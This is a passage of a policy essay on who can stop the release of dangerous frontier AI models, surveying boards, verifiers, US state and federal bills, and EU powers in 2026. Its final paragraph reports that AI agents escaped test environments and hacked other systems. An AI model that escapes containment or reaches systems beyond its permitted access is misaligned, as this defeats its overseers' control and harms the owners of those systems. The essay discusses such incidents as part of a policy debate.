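A board can overrule managers who want to launch. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the same six companies promised to create board committees to consider auditors' reports. Directors can demand documents and dismiss the chief executive, but they usually represent shareholders and often depend on managers for information. A trust whose members own no shares has less reason to favour a profitable release, but it needs its own access to the evidence and the authority to stop a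 launch. Anthropic's trust approves a reviewer, which is a much weaker power than stopping a launch.

Investors can withhold money for the next model, and insurers can refuse cover. Both have an incentive to prevent losses, but only up to the amount they have at risk. An insurer that covers the first $500 million of damage loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $10 billion. A rich developer can do without insurance unless the law or its customers require it.

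Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for a system in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private verifiers test whether models meet them. Fathom is an advocacy group that has spent two years developing this system. A verifier sees the evidence and may lose its licence if it approves a dangerous model. But if developers can choose among competing verifiers, the most lenient may get the most business. Fathom reports that Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's plan would let developers hire their own auditors.

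A government can bind every developer in its territory and is the only one of these parties that represents people with no connection to the company. It can also be slow or favour some companies. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and says it is still unclear which models it covers.

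Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and publishing successful attacks would help criminals. A regulator can keep the questions and attacks secret and still publish the threshold, its decision and the main reasons. If it doesn't publish those, outsiders can't tell whether it favours certain companies, as the IMF favoured countries with powerful allies.

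The government's verifier also needs to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Informal reporting gives officials a way to put pressure on the staff, though it doesn't prove that they have changed any test results.

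Giving several parties a veto stops more dangerous models, but also more safe ones. Suppose each party wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, independently of the others. If three parties must agree, they approve fewer than 1% of the dangerous models but refuse about 27% of the safe ones. That trade-off may be reasonable for publishing weights, which nobody can reverse, but it is harder to justify for giving twenty testers access. The benefit is smaller if all three parties rely on the same flawed test.

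### What the law provides

U.S. state laws have so far concentrated on audits and disclosure. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced on 15 May and sent to committee, would also require annual reviews. A verifier would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, whether its redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, but it would still choose the verifier. From 2029 it would have to choose one accredited by the state. The plants in Gujarat also had to use certified auditors, who gave false readings, so accreditation alone may not be enough. The bill would also require the verifier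 to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report and let the attorney general inspect the full version.

Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of independent verification in May, and Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April, according to Fathom. A voluntary scheme can give verifiers practice, but the developers who most need checking may not join.

Federal proposals go further. On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft under which licensed organisations would monitor frontier models. If a model posed an imminent threat, the organisations would notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could ask a court to stop it. The draft would also override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about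 the dangers of advanced AI.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses such organisations but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

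The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, and it is the only one they describe as testing models before internal use. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

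Anthropic circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing protects a developer from an arbitrary refusal, but imminent risk is hard to prove for a model that has not yet harmed anyone. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Fathom had reported in June that Anthropic's policy framework would let the government block or deter a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

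| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditor | The audit is annual and not a condition of release |
| New York S. 10373 | Introduced in May and sent to committee | Verifier chosen by the developer | Nobody, but breaches could bring fines |
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | Discussion draft, followed by a revised bill from Trahan | Licensed organisations | A court |
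| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent organisations | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent organisations | The federal government, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, not law | Evaluators without licences | A court |
| EU AI Act | In force, with new powers since August | European Commission | European Commission |

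The European Union already has some of the powers that American lawmakers are debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. These powers apply to American companies that sell there, which reduces the advantage a careless foreign rival would gain. The Commission can't stop a company from developing a model elsewhere and never offering it in Europe. Companies could promise to delay if competitors are equally careful, as Anthropic has, but the Commission can act without waiting for every developer to agree.

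The Commission may soon have to decide how far its powers cover internal testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.
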